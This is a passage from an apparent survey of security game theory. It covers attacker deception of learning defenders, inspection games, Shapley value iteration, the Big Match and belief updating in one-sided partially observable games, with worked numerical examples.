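The defender could try to learn the attacker's aims by watching the attacker's actions, but the attacker can exploit that. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, while the attacker gains 3 from A and 1 from B. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A with probability 3/4, which makes the two targets equally attractive to the attacker.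 If the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour by striking A, the defender loses 1/4 on average and the attacker gains 3/4.

Suppose the defender has to learn these payoffs by trying different odds of guarding each target and seeing which one the attacker chooses. The attacker can behave as if A were worth only 1. The defender then concludes that the targets are equally attractive and splits the guard's time evenly. The attacker strikes A and gains 3/2, and the defender loses 1/2. The even split is the defender's maximin strategy, which the defender could have computed without observing the attacker.

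Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this type, leading the defender to play a maximin strategy is always among the attacker's best deceptions. If that strategy guards every target some of the time but none all of the time, the attacker can induce it by pretending to have payoffs exactly opposite to the defender's. The proof assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence after the learning period and that any losses during that period are negligible.

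The defender can counter the deception by departing from the strategy that is optimal for the learned payoffs. In the example, the defender can guard A with probability 0.50 and B with probability 0.49. An attacker who is pretending to value both targets equally then has to strike B to keep up the pretence, and gains only about 1/2, less than the 3/4 available from honest play. Gan and colleagues extend this idea to a method for computing a policy that assigns a defence to each apparent type of attacker, which the defender announces in advance. In their tests on randomly generated games, such policies did much better than ignoring the deception.

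### Costs and deterrence

Many departures from strict opposition come from costs. A defender pays for guards and loses working time when machines go offline, and the attacker usually gains nothing from either. In a single-stage game, a cost that depends only on the defender's action can be credited to the attacker, which makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's best responses. Suppose guarding A costs an extra 0.2. Crediting this to the attacker whenever the defender guards A adds the same amount to the payoffs from attacking A and B, so the attacker's choice between them is unaffected. The defender still guards A three times out of four, and the value falls from −0.75 to −0.90.

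This argument can fail in a game with several stages, because the attacker's actions now can affect what the defender spends later. If every alarm takes the defender an hour to investigate, an attacker whose payoff is exactly opposed to the defender's will set off alarms just to waste that hour, though a thief probably would not. The maximin guarantee still holds if the model counts the hours correctly, but the defender may prepare for harassment that never comes and ignore alarms that deserve attention.

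Attackers have their own costs and motives. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, mention the cost of mounting an attack and the propaganda value of a target, which may not matter much to the defender. They add that the security games used in practice are not zero-sum.

Suppose that in the two-target game striking B costs the attacker 0.5 and striking A costs nothing. If the guard is at A with probability p, the attacker expects 3(1 − p) from A and p − 0.5 from B. These are equal at p = 7/8. The three solutions now come apart:

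| Solution | Probability of guarding A | Defender's expected payoff if the cost is real | Worst case for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 3/4 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Nash equilibrium | 7/8 | −0.75 | −0.875 |
| Commitment | just under 7/8 | about −0.375 | about −0.875 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker strikes A only a quarter of the time. If the defender announces that it will guard A with probability just under 7/8, the attacker slightly prefers A and always strikes there, even though A is better guarded. This halves the defender's expected loss. But if the defender has overestimated the attacker's cost of striking B, the attacker strikes B instead, and the defender loses more than under maximin play. The Nash strategy is the worst of the three here because it earns no more than maximin and guarantees less.

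Assuming strictly opposed payoffs also obscures deterrence. Under this assumption, the attacker strikes whenever there is any chance of doing damage, unless a failed strike benefits the defender. Suppose instead that the attacker loses 1 from any strike, through travel or the risk of prison. Against the maximin guarding strategy, the attacker expects 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 from either target and stays at home, but the zero-sum model still predicts a loss of 0.75 for the defender. The model also fails to show that the guard could be off duty for almost a third of the time, since guarding A slightly more than two thirds of the time and B very occasionally is enough to keep the attacker away.

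### Games that are nearly zero-sum

The equivalences still hold in some games that are not zero-sum. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number does not change which strategies are best for that player. If a company always loses ten times what a thief gains, the game is not zero-sum, but dividing the company's payoffs by ten makes it zero-sum.

In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a defender who places sensors in a network and an attacker who chooses routes to valuable targets or stays away. In their model, if the defender's payoff is always the attacker's payoff multiplied by −λ, where λ is a fixed positive number, the defender gets the same payoff in a Nash equilibrium as from committing to a mixed strategy. It also no longer matters how the attacker breaks ties, because options that are equally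 good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

They also prove a result under the weaker condition that detection changes the defender's payoff by λ times as much as it changes the attacker's, with the same λ for every target. The sum C of the defender's payoff and λ times the attacker's then depends only on what the attacker does. In every Nash equilibrium, the attacker still gets the lowest payoff that the defender can enforce, and commitment raises the defender's payoff above its Nash level by at most the difference between the highest and lowest values of C. In the example where striking B lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.5, λ is 1 and C is 0 for A and −0.5 for B. Commitment can therefore raise the defender's payoff by at most 0.5, and the actual increase is 0.375.

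Game theorists call a game strategically zero-sum if they can make it zero-sum by rescaling each player's payoffs and adding amounts that depend only on the other player's action. Korzhyk and colleagues show that even some simple security games are not strategically zero-sum. In one of their examples, the attacker values three targets equally, while the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third. The defender's maximin strategy is to cover them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which guarantees an expected payoff of 6/11. If the defender instead covers each target about a third of the time, but the third very slightly less than the others, the attacker goes there and the defender gets almost 1. With the same coverage, the defender gets only about 1/3 if the attacker has a private reason to prefer the first target.

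A general-sum model is worth using when the defender has good evidence about the attacker's motives. Otherwise, the defender may do better with the maximin strategy, whose payoff does not depend on guessing those motives correctly.

### A moving defence without opposed payoffs

Moving target defence means changing a system, or moving protection within it, so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models it as a repeated game without assuming opposed payoffs. At each stage the defender protects one of K devices and the attacker strikes one. The defender gains S for stopping an attack, and the attacker gains R for striking an unprotected device. Moving the protection reduces the defender's payoff, and attacking reduces the attacker's, whether or not the device is protected. Both care about their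 average payoff over an unlimited number of stages.

The usual solution for such a model is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker chooses a best response, breaking ties in the defender's favour. In a zero-sum game that simply repeats, the defender loses nothing by using the same maximin probabilities every night. When the payoffs are not opposed, memory can be valuable because the defender can use tomorrow's protection to reward or punish what the attacker does today. Cheng and colleagues therefore let each side's probabilities depend on both sides' actions at the previous stage.

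Finding the best strategy of this kind is expensive. The program that computes it has K³ yes-or-no variables, which means 1,000 for ten devices, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with that number. As a cheaper alternative, Cheng and colleagues use a zero-determinant strategy, an idea that William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The defender chooses its odds so that the two players' long-run average payoffs satisfy

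α × (defender's average) + β × (attacker's average) + γ = 0

whatever the attacker does. The defender picks α, β and γ, within limits that depend on the payoffs. In favourable cases the line slopes upwards, so an attacker who improves its own average also improves the defender's. This could never happen with strictly opposed payoffs.

The computing time for this strategy grows only with the cube of K. The strategy can never do better than the Stackelberg strategy against a best-responding attacker, but in the simulated network of connected devices, the loss from using it instead was small in every scenario and zero in some.

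The payoffs in that experiment are closer to zero-sum than they look. On every device, protection raises the defender's payoff by S and lowers the attacker's by R, so a single stage meets the common-ratio condition of Lin and colleagues with λ = S/R. The formula also subtracts the average cost of moving protection to the attacked device from the defender's payoff, even if the protection went somewhere else. The experiment is therefore better evidence about computing time than about how moving costs should affect a real schedule.

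### Solutions for games with many stages

A Nash equilibrium of a dynamic game specifies what each player would do in every situation, but it requires only that no player can expect to gain by switching plans alone at the start of the game. Game theorists have several stricter definitions of equilibrium.

In a stationary equilibrium, both players use stationary strategies, and neither can gain by switching to any other strategy, including one that depends on the whole history. A player who can see a stationary opponent's state faces a Markov decision process, so if any strategy improves on the current one, a stationary strategy does too. In that case, it is enough to check that neither player can gain by switching to another stationary strategy.

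Subgame perfection requires a strategy to remain optimal after an opponent's mistake. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game can probe a target before striking, and that the probe reveals where the strike will come. Probing is a mistake, because the defender can then guard the revealed target and lose nothing. A defender who ignores the probe and keeps to the 3/4 mixture still guarantees −3/4, so this strategy is maximin for the game as a whole, but it is not subgame perfect, because guarding the revealed target would do better. If both players see the state, a stationary strategy that is maximin from every state is subgame perfect, because after any history it is optimal for the game that remains.

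If the defender cannot see the state, there may be no point after the start at which both players know where they are in the game, so subgame perfection rules out very little. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium specifies beliefs as well as strategies. Each player's strategy must be optimal given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The rule does not apply after an event that has probability zero under those strategies, such as an alarm from a machine that no attacker would touch. The modeller then has to specify the belief separately, and different choices can support different equilibria.

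*Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* rejects refining beliefs as an approach to stealthy intrusions, because it takes data from many incidents, which the defender is trying to prevent. The paper instead assumes that the intruder could be anywhere and has the defender apply countermeasures at random across the system. In its example, an intruder has eight routes to full control of the third machine in a small network, and each route is one attacker action in a single payoff table. The method needs no beliefs, but the defence does not react to alarms, which may be the best information the defender has.

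An attacker can also give away hidden information through its actions. *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Zheng, Jung and Lin, 2021) studies games in which only the attacker sees the state but both players learn each other's actions at the end of every stage. An intruder who always makes the most damaging move from the machine it controls soon reveals which machine that is, so it may do better over the whole game by holding back to stay hidden. Zheng and colleagues prove that the players can achieve an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, which allows a small shortfall ε, in any game with a fixed number of stages.

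### Approximate equilibrium and exploitability

Modellers usually have to accept approximate solutions to large games. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. If ε is small compared with the stakes, the difference from an exact equilibrium may not matter in practice.

For a single defender strategy y, the natural measure is exploitability, the shortfall from the value against a best-responding attacker:

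v − min over x of u(y, x).

In the two-target game, a guard who splits the time evenly loses 1.5 against the best response, so this strategy's exploitability is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. If the attacker strikes each target half the time, the defender can guard A and lose only 0.5, so the attacker's exploitability is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

The exploitability of a pair of strategies is the sum of the two shortfalls. The value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

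exploitability of (y, x) = max over y′ of u(y′, x) − min over x′ of u(y, x′).

For the two even splits, this is −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1, which equals 0.75 + 0.25. A modeller can therefore measure how far a pair is from equilibrium without knowing the value of the game. If the result is ε, neither player can gain more than ε by switching. Some papers report half of this sum, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

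The formula requires exact best responses, which can be hard to find. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's best response to a randomised placement of sensors is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network. Their quicker method generates a limited set of promising routes. It matched an exhaustive search in 992 of 1,000 cases, and all eight failures were on the largest random networks in that comparison, which had only eight nodes. If a search misses the attacker's best response, the defence looks less exploitable than it is. The same caution applies to testing a defence by training an opponent against it, as Littman did with his soccer players. Such a test can prove that a weakness exists but can't rule one out, because an opponent that fails may just be a poor one.

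### Games without a value

This assumes the game has a value. A game with finitely many actions and a fixed, finite number of stages always has one, but a game with infinitely many actions may not. For example, suppose each player names a whole number, and whoever names the higher number wins 1 from the other. However the defender randomizes, the attacker can name a number high enough to win almost certainly, so the defender can guarantee nothing better than −1. By the same reasoning, the attacker cannot hold the defender to anything less than +1.

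The numbers do not have to be unbounded. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe gave an example in which the defender picks a number d between 0 and 1 and the attacker picks a number a in the same range. The defender's payoff is

- −1 if a is greater than d by less than 1/2
- 0 if a equals d or is greater by exactly 1/2
- +1 otherwise.

Even with mixed strategies, the defender can guarantee at most 1/3, and the attacker cannot hold the defender below 3/7. The order of commitment therefore matters, and the exploitability of any pair of strategies is at least 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21. This gap arises because the payoff jumps at the two boundaries. If the modeller changes the payoff on both boundaries from 0 to +1, or on both to −1, the game has a value again.

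## Games in which both sides see the state

When both sides know the current state, the game breaks up into small payoff tables, one for each state, which a short calculation or a linear program can solve. But the entries in each table depend on the values of later states. The players can find these values by working backwards from the last stage or, if there is no last stage, by starting with a guess and improving it.

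### Dresher's inspection game

In an early example, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should use a limited number of inspections to check that another country is keeping an agreement, such as a limit on military production or a ban on nuclear tests.

The game has n periods, and the inspector, who is the defender, can inspect in m of them. The attacker may violate the agreement at most once. In each period the inspector decides whether to inspect and the attacker decides whether to violate, each without knowing the other's choice. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, which ends the game and gives the inspector a payoff of 1. The inspector's payoff is −1 if a violation is missed and 0 if the attacker never violates. The attacker sees every inspection, so both sides know how many are left.

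Take two periods and one inspection, and look at the second period first. If the inspector has already used the inspection, the attacker can violate safely, which is worth −1. If the inspector still has it, the attacker complies and the payoff is 0. These numbers go into the table for the first period:

| | Attacker complies | Attacker violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −1 | 1 |
| Don't inspect | 0 | −1 |

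If the inspector inspects with probability p, the inspector's expected payoff is −p when the attacker complies and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 when the attacker violates. The two payoffs are equal at p = 1/3, so the value is −1/3. The inspector saves the inspection with probability 2/3 because it deters a violation only while it is unused.

Working backwards from the last stage like this is called backward induction. With v(n, m) for the value when n periods and m inspections remain, the table for any period is:

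| | Attacker complies | Attacker violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | v(n − 1, m − 1) | 1 |
| Don't inspect | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

The value is 0 if at least as many inspections as periods remain, and −1 if periods remain but no inspections do. Every other value follows from the values of games one period shorter.

There is also a direct formula. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, derives it for a more general game that includes Dresher's. Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and let s(n, m) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m). Then

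v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m), and the inspector inspects with probability p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m).

To check this, note that s(n, m) = s(n − 1, m − 1) + s(n − 1, m), so 1 − p = s(n − 1, m) / s(n, m). If the attacker complies in the current period, the inspector expects

p · v(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p) · v(n − 1, m) = −[C(n − 2, m − 1) + C(n − 2, m)] / s(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m).

If the attacker violates, the inspector expects

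p − (1 − p) = [s(n − 1, m − 1) − s(n − 1, m)] / s(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m).

The two are the same, so the inspector can guarantee this amount. Von Stengel shows that the attacker can also prevent the inspector from getting more.

For an agreement that runs for twelve months, the formula gives these results:

| Inspections | Value to the inspector | Chance of an inspection in the first month |
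|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.08 |
| 3 | −0.55 | 0.22 |
| 6 | −0.18 | 0.41 |
| 9 | −0.01 | 0.49 |

The single inspection has a 1 in 13 chance of falling in each of the first eleven months and a 2 in 13 chance of falling in the last. An attacker who reaches the last month without seeing an inspection knows one is coming and complies.

### What the inspector does not need to know

The recursion assumes both sides are fully informed, but a real inspector who skips a period will not usually learn whether a violation took place. This makes no difference in Dresher's game, because the attacker has nothing left to do after a missed violation and the inspector's later choices don't matter. The inspector can therefore act as if the violation were still to come.

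Von Stengel shows that this also works when the attacker can violate up to k times and keeps the reward from each success, provided that detection still ends the game. With three periods, one inspection and rewards of 1, allowing a second violation lowers the value from −1/2 to −3/4, but the inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. In general the best odds depend only on the numbers of periods and inspections left, so the inspector doesn't need to know how many violations have succeeded. The rewards can also differ, since the theft that completes the material for a bomb, for example, may be worth far more than earlier ones. But the penalty for getting caught has to be proportional to the reward at stake. Otherwise the best odds depend on how many violations have already succeeded, and it matters whether the inspector knows that number.

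The solution depends heavily on the assumption that detection ends the game. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis solve a version in which the attacker can break the rules in every period, even after getting caught. Their example is a firm with truckloads of toxic waste that it can either dump in a river or dispose of legally at a cost. With payoffs equivalent to Dresher's, 20 periods and one inspection, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/2 and expects a total payoff of about −18. If detection ends the game, von Stengel's formulas give a probability of 1/21 and a total of about −9. The probability is lower because an attacker caught early loses the chance to commit further violations, so a much smaller risk of getting caught is enough to make violating no better than complying.

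Von Stengel also considers inspectors who would rather see no violation than catch one, which makes the game non-zero-sum. If such an inspector can commit to the equilibrium odds in advance, the attacker complies as long as any inspections remain.

### Permanent damage

Backward induction also gives the odds for the game with one guard and two targets in which a destroyed target stays destroyed. The last night is the same as a single play, so its value is −0.75. On the night before, a failed strike leaves both targets standing, which is worth −0.75. A successful strike costs 3 at A or 1 at B, and nothing afterwards. If the defender guards A with probability p, the expected payoff is

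- −0.75p − 3(1 − p) if the attacker strikes A
- −p − 0.75(1 − p) if the attacker strikes B.

These are equal at p = 0.9, where the value is −0.975. With three nights left, the probability rises to 0.988.

Renault explains that in every stochastic game with a fixed number of stages, the players need to know only the current state and the number of stages left.

### Shapley's operator

If the game has no last stage, there is nowhere to start the backward calculation. Shapley solved this problem for discounted games. The method works as follows:

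1. Guess a value V(s) for every state s.
2. In each state, build a payoff table. For each pair of actions, add the stage payoff to γ times the average guess for the next state.
3. Solve each table. Its value is the new V(s).
4. Repeat from step 2 until the values barely change.

Written as a formula, one round replaces V with TV, where

(TV)(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ].

Here "val" means the value of the table whose rows are the defender's actions a and whose columns are the attacker's actions b, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. T is called Shapley's operator, and applying it repeatedly is called value iteration. Starting from V = 0 in every state, n applications of T give the value of the n-stage game, so value iteration is backward induction with one more stage added each time.

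### A target that gives the attacker a foothold

Now suppose that B is a minor server from which an intruder can reach the rest of a network. If an attack on B succeeds, the defender loses 1 and the game moves to a foothold state, in which the defender loses 2 in every later stage. If an attack on A succeeds, the defender loses 3. After any outcome except a successful attack on B, the defender restores the system and the same game repeats. The discount factor is 1/2.

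Neither side can change anything in the foothold state, so its value needs no guessing. It is −2 − 1 − 1/2 − … = −4. A successful attack on B therefore costs 1 now and half of 4 later, or 3 in total. With V for the value of the intact state, the table is:

| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | V/2 | −3 |
| Defender guards B | −3 + V/2 | V/2 |

Starting from V = 0, value iteration gives:

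| Round | Value of the intact state | Probability of guarding A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | 0.500 |
| 2 | −2.04 | 0.571 |
| 3 | −2.21 | 0.602 |
| 4 | −2.27 | 0.613 |
| 5 | −2.28 | 0.616 |
| Limit | −2.29 | 0.618 |

The defender guards A about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent when the two sides meet only once. B needs more protection because losing it has lasting consequences.

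The defender guards A more than B, even though the defender loses 3 from a successful attack on either target, because an attacker who hits A can attack again in the next stage, while one who takes B gives up all further attacks. Future play from the intact state is worth −2.29/2, or about −1.15, to the defender today. Compared with a failed attack, success at A lowers the defender's payoff by 3, but success at B lowers it by only 3 − 1.15 = 1.85. The defender divides the guard's time between A and B in proportion to these two numbers, so A's share is 3/(3 + 1.85), or about 0.618. The first round of value iteration gives an even split because it sets the value of future play to zero.

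The answer also depends on how long the contest is likely to last. At a discount factor of 0.9, a foothold is worth −20, and the defender guards A only 44 per cent of the time. So a modeller who gets the discount factor wrong may send the guard to the wrong target more than half the time.

### Why the guesses converge

If two payoff tables of the same size differ by at most δ in every cell, their values also differ by at most δ. The defender can play the second table with the move probabilities that are optimal for the first, which guarantees at least the first table's value minus δ. The same argument works with the tables swapped. *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games* (Federgruen, 1980) gives a short proof along these lines.

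If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in any state, the corresponding entries in the tables built from them differ by at most γd, because the stage payoffs are the same and the future part of each entry is γ times an average of guesses. The new values therefore also differ by at most γd. This makes the operator T a contraction, so only one set of values can satisfy V = TV, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, whatever the first guess was.

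Ten rounds are enough to cut the error by a factor of 1,000 when γ = 1/2, but it can take 66 rounds when γ = 0.9 and 688 when γ = 0.99. The players can also tell when to stop, because if the last round changed no value by more than δ, every value is within γδ/(1 − γ) of the truth. In the foothold example, the third round changed the value by 0.18, so the error was at most 0.18, and it was actually 0.08.

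The solution V = TV also shows why stationary strategies are enough. Suppose that in every state the defender uses the best odds for the table built from V. Then, whatever the attacker does and whatever has happened before,

expected value of [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)] ≥ V(sₜ)

at every stage t. Multiply this by γᵗ⁻¹ and add up all the stages. The future value on the left at each stage cancels with the value on the right at the next, leaving

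expected value of [r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] ≥ V(s₁).

The attacker can use the optimal probabilities from the same tables to keep the defender from getting more than V(s₁), so V(s₁) is the value of the game. The attacker gains nothing from being able to remember everything and change plans at any time.

Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, proves a version of this that allows for small errors. If the defender's randomized choice in each state's table does at most ε worse than the best one, the total shortfall is at most ε/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, an error of 0.01 per stage can add up to 1 over the whole game, so a long contest needs more accurate calculation as well as more rounds.

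Attia and Oliu-Barton note in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2019) that Shapley's method also covers games whose chance of ending depends on the state and the players' actions. The proof of convergence still works if the chance of ending at every stage is at least some fixed positive number.

### When the long-run average counts

A defender who expects to operate indefinitely may not want to discount future payoffs, and the usual alternative is the average payoff per stage over a very long time. This can be a poor measure of security because delaying a loss doesn't improve the average. In the foothold game, the defender's best long-run average is −2, because if the attacker strikes B a third of the time, guarding A soon loses B and guarding B gives an average payoff of −2 per stage. A defender who always guards A loses B in the first stage but also gets −2, since a single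 early loss has no effect on the average. Holding out for a thousand stages would not improve that score.

The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, is the standard example of why the theory is harder without discounting. In a security version, an intruder attacks or stays quiet each night, and the defender waits or raids. The defender can raid only once. A raid during an attack catches the intruder for good, but a raid on a quiet night fails and leaves the defender unable to stop later attacks.

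| | Intruder attacks | Intruder lies low |
|---|---|---|
| Defender raids | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |
| Defender waits | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |

The intruder can hold the defender to an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin every night to decide whether to attack. Getting 1/2 is much harder for the defender. If the defender raids with the same positive probability every night, the intruder can refrain from attacking until the raid fails, and the long-run average is 0. If the defender never raids, the intruder attacks every night, and the average is again 0. Renault notes that varying the probability by date doesn't help either.

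A discount factor γ removes the problem. The defender can guarantee a discounted average of 1/2 by raiding each night with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is about 1 per cent at γ = 0.99. But the right probability shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, so no single probability works for every long game.

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a solution in 1968, which was to make the chance of a raid depend on the intruder's record. Let m be the number of quiet nights so far minus the number of nights with an attack, and choose a whole number M. Each night the defender raids with probability

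1/(m + M + 1)².

With M = 9, the chance is 1 in 100 at the start. It rises to 1 in 25 when attacks outnumber quiet nights by five, and to certainty when they outnumber them by nine. It falls to 1 in 400 when quiet nights outnumber attacks by ten. An intruder who attacks often is therefore likely to be caught during an attack, while one who rarely attacks gives the defender good payoffs in the meantime. Renault proves that over T nights this strategy guarantees an average payoff of at least M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T). For M = 9 and 1,000 nights that is about 0.446, and a larger M brings the guarantee closer to 1/2 if the game is long enough.

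Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in the early 1980s that something similar is possible in every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. Each such game has a long-run value, the limit of the discounted values, measured as averages per stage, as γ approaches 1. For any ε > 0, each player has a strategy that comes within ε of this value in every sufficiently long game, without knowing when the game will end. At each stage, the player in their proof chooses actions with the probabilities that are optimal for some discount factor. The player raises that factor after good payoffs, giving the future more weight, and lowers it after bad ones.

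These strategies need more information than those for discounted games, in which a player can play optimally by looking only at the current state. Attia and Oliu-Barton stress that the long-run result depends on the players observing the payoff at each stage. In the Big Match, a defender who can't tell nights with an attack from nights without one cannot keep the count.

Federgruen studied games that avoid these difficulties because play settles into a single group of states, regardless of where it starts or which stationary strategies the players use. A network that can always recover from a break-in may fit this description, but one where the attacker can end up either with a permanent foothold or permanently locked out does not. In these games, both players have optimal stationary strategies for the long-run average payoff, and a version of value iteration without discounting finds them.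 At each iteration, the smallest and largest increases in value across the states bound the long-run average from below and above, so the players know how accurate the answer is.

For games outside this class, computing the long-run value takes a lot of computation. Attia and Oliu-Barton found a formula that lets a computer test whether a proposed value for one starting state is too high or too low, and repeating the test narrows the range that contains the true value. The test uses a table with a row for each of the defender's pure stationary strategies. If the defender has two actions in each of 20 states, the table has more than a million rows.

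### A power grid with 2,000 voltages

Value iteration is simple, but it requires storing a number for every state and solving a payoff table for each one in every round. This becomes impossible when the state is a long list of physical measurements. A power grid model that records only whether the voltage is high or low at each of 2,000 points has 2²⁰⁰⁰ states.

*Dynamical low-rank equilibrium computation for stochastic games between advanced persistent threats* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tackles this problem for moving target defence against persistent intruders. In its simulated grid, the attacker can disturb the voltages through three channels and the defender can counteract this through five. At every stage, both sides simultaneously choose how strongly to use each of their channels.

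They train a neural network to estimate a state's value from the voltages, instead of storing a value for every state. In each round, they apply Shapley's operator at a sample of states, using the network's current estimates of future value, and then adjust the network to fit the results. For 1,000 voltages, the main part of an ordinary network of this kind is a table of about a million adjustable numbers.

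A few combinations of voltages may be enough to estimate the value, because the two sides act through only a few channels and the payoff depends on only a few indicators of the grid's condition. Tian and colleagues build the large table out of much smaller ones, which limits the network to a chosen number of combinations, called the rank. The combinations that matter can change from round to round, so the method doubles the rank before each adjustment to let the network pick up new ones, then keeps the most important half. The method stopped improving early when the researchers switched off the search for new combinations, and it became unstable when they skipped the cut back to half.

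With 1,000 voltages and a rank of 5, the method removed about 94 per cent of the network's adjustable numbers and reduced the defender's utility by 2.3 per cent. With 2,000 voltages and a rank of 10, each round needed about one twelfth of the ordinary network's arithmetic and ran about four times as fast. With 100 voltages, the method needed more arithmetic than the ordinary network, and it became worthwhile only at around 500.

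The exact value of this game is unknown, so Tian and colleagues use the full-sized network as the baseline. The 2.3 per cent loss therefore measures the effect of compression, not how exploitable the defender's strategy is. In their experiments, they never train an attacker to beat the finished defence. They prove that the estimates come within a bounded error of the true value, using the same contraction argument as for ordinary value iteration. But the bound they calculated in advance was about 3,000, while the distance they measured from the full-sized network was about 2, so the guarantee is too loose to be of much practical use.

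The model assumes that both sides see the whole state, a more basic limit that Tian and colleagues acknowledge, but persistent intruders rely on staying hidden. The attacker's possible actions include feeding false data into the system, yet the defender's strategy treats every voltage reading as correct.

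## Games in which only the attacker sees the state

Shapley's method gives the defender a set of odds for each state, which is little use to a defender who cannot tell an intact network from a compromised one. Researchers often model this as a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which the attacker sees everything that has happened so far, while the defender sees only its own actions and imperfect signals such as alarms. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory of these games and gives the first practical algorithm for solving them.

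### What each side knows

Chance draws the starting state, with odds that both sides know. Each stage then goes as follows:

1. The attacker learns the current state s. The defender does not.
2. The defender chooses an action a and the attacker an action b, simultaneously.
3. The defender receives the payoff r(s, a, b) but does not see it.
4. Chance draws a signal o and the next state s′ with probability P(o, s′ | s, a, b).
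5. The defender learns o. The attacker learns both o and a.

The payoff stays hidden from the defender because a defender who saw the losses add up would know about the intrusion. A modeller who thinks the defender would notice some losses can include them in the defender's signal.

The defender can base its strategy only on its own past actions and the signals it has received, while the attacker can use the current state and all past states, actions and signals. The attacker is uncertain only about the defender's action in the current stage (*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, 2019).

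The defender still has a chance if the attacker can't see the defender's next move in advance. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Horák and Bošanský, 2016) gives an example in which a pursuer, the defender, chooses among three places. If the evader sees each move before responding, the pursuer never catches the evader. If they move simultaneously and the pursuer picks each place with equal probability, the pursuer catches the evader in the first round with probability 1/3, even though the evader knows the pursuer's position and these probabilities.

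### From an alert to a belief

A defender who cannot see the state can still work out how likely each state is. Suppose the attacker is already in the network with probability 0.10. An attacker who is outside enters during the night with probability 0.20, and one who is inside stays. By morning, the probability that the attacker is inside is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28.

The detection software sounds an alert with probability 0.5 if there is an intruder and 0.1 if there is not. The probability of a genuine alert is therefore 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14, and the probability of a false one is 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072. If an alert sounds, the defender's belief that there is an intruder should be

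0.14 / (0.14 + 0.072) ≈ 0.66.

If the night is quiet, the belief should be 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.648), or about 0.18. This is higher than the original 0.10 because the attacker has had another night to get in, and the software misses half of all intrusions.

In general, let β(s) be the defender's belief that the state is s, and let x(b | s) be the probability that the attacker chooses action b in state s. After taking action a and receiving signal o, the defender's new belief is

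β′(s′) = Σ β(s) x(b | s) P(o, s′ | s, a, b) / Pr(o),

where the sum runs over the current states s and the attacker's actions b, and Pr(o) is the total probability of the signal.

If the attacker really did enter at a fixed rate of 0.20, the defender would have no opponent to outguess. The problem would be a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a one-player decision problem in which the player does not see the state. The belief then summarises everything useful in the player's history, so the player can treat it as the state and solve

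V(β) = max over a of [ Σ β(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | β, a) V(β′) ].

The first sum is the expected payoff at the current stage, and the second is the value of the next belief, averaged over the possible signals. Storing the belief instead of the history saves a great deal of memory. With two actions and two signals per stage, there are about a trillion possible histories after 20 stages, but if there are only two states, one number describes the belief.

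In a game, however, the attacker chooses the entry rate. If the defender had assumed a rate of 0.02 instead of 0.20, the probability of an intrusion by morning would have been 0.118, and the belief after an alert would have been 0.40 instead of 0.66. The same alert can therefore lead to quite different beliefs, depending on which strategy the defender assumes the attacker is using.

### How equilibrium settles the entry rate

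The defender's belief about the state depends on the attacker's strategy, but the attacker's best strategy depends on the defender's response, which depends on that belief. Finding an equilibrium therefore requires solving for the strategy and the belief together.

Suppose that after the night, the defender either shuts the network down or carries on, and the game then ends. The defender's payoffs are:

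| | Intruder inside | No intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | −4 |
| Carry on | −1 | 0 |

Shutting down gains the defender 1 by catching an intruder, but loses 4 in work if there is none. A defender who believes there is an intruder with probability β expects 5β − 4 from shutting down and −β from carrying on. These are equal at β = 2/3.

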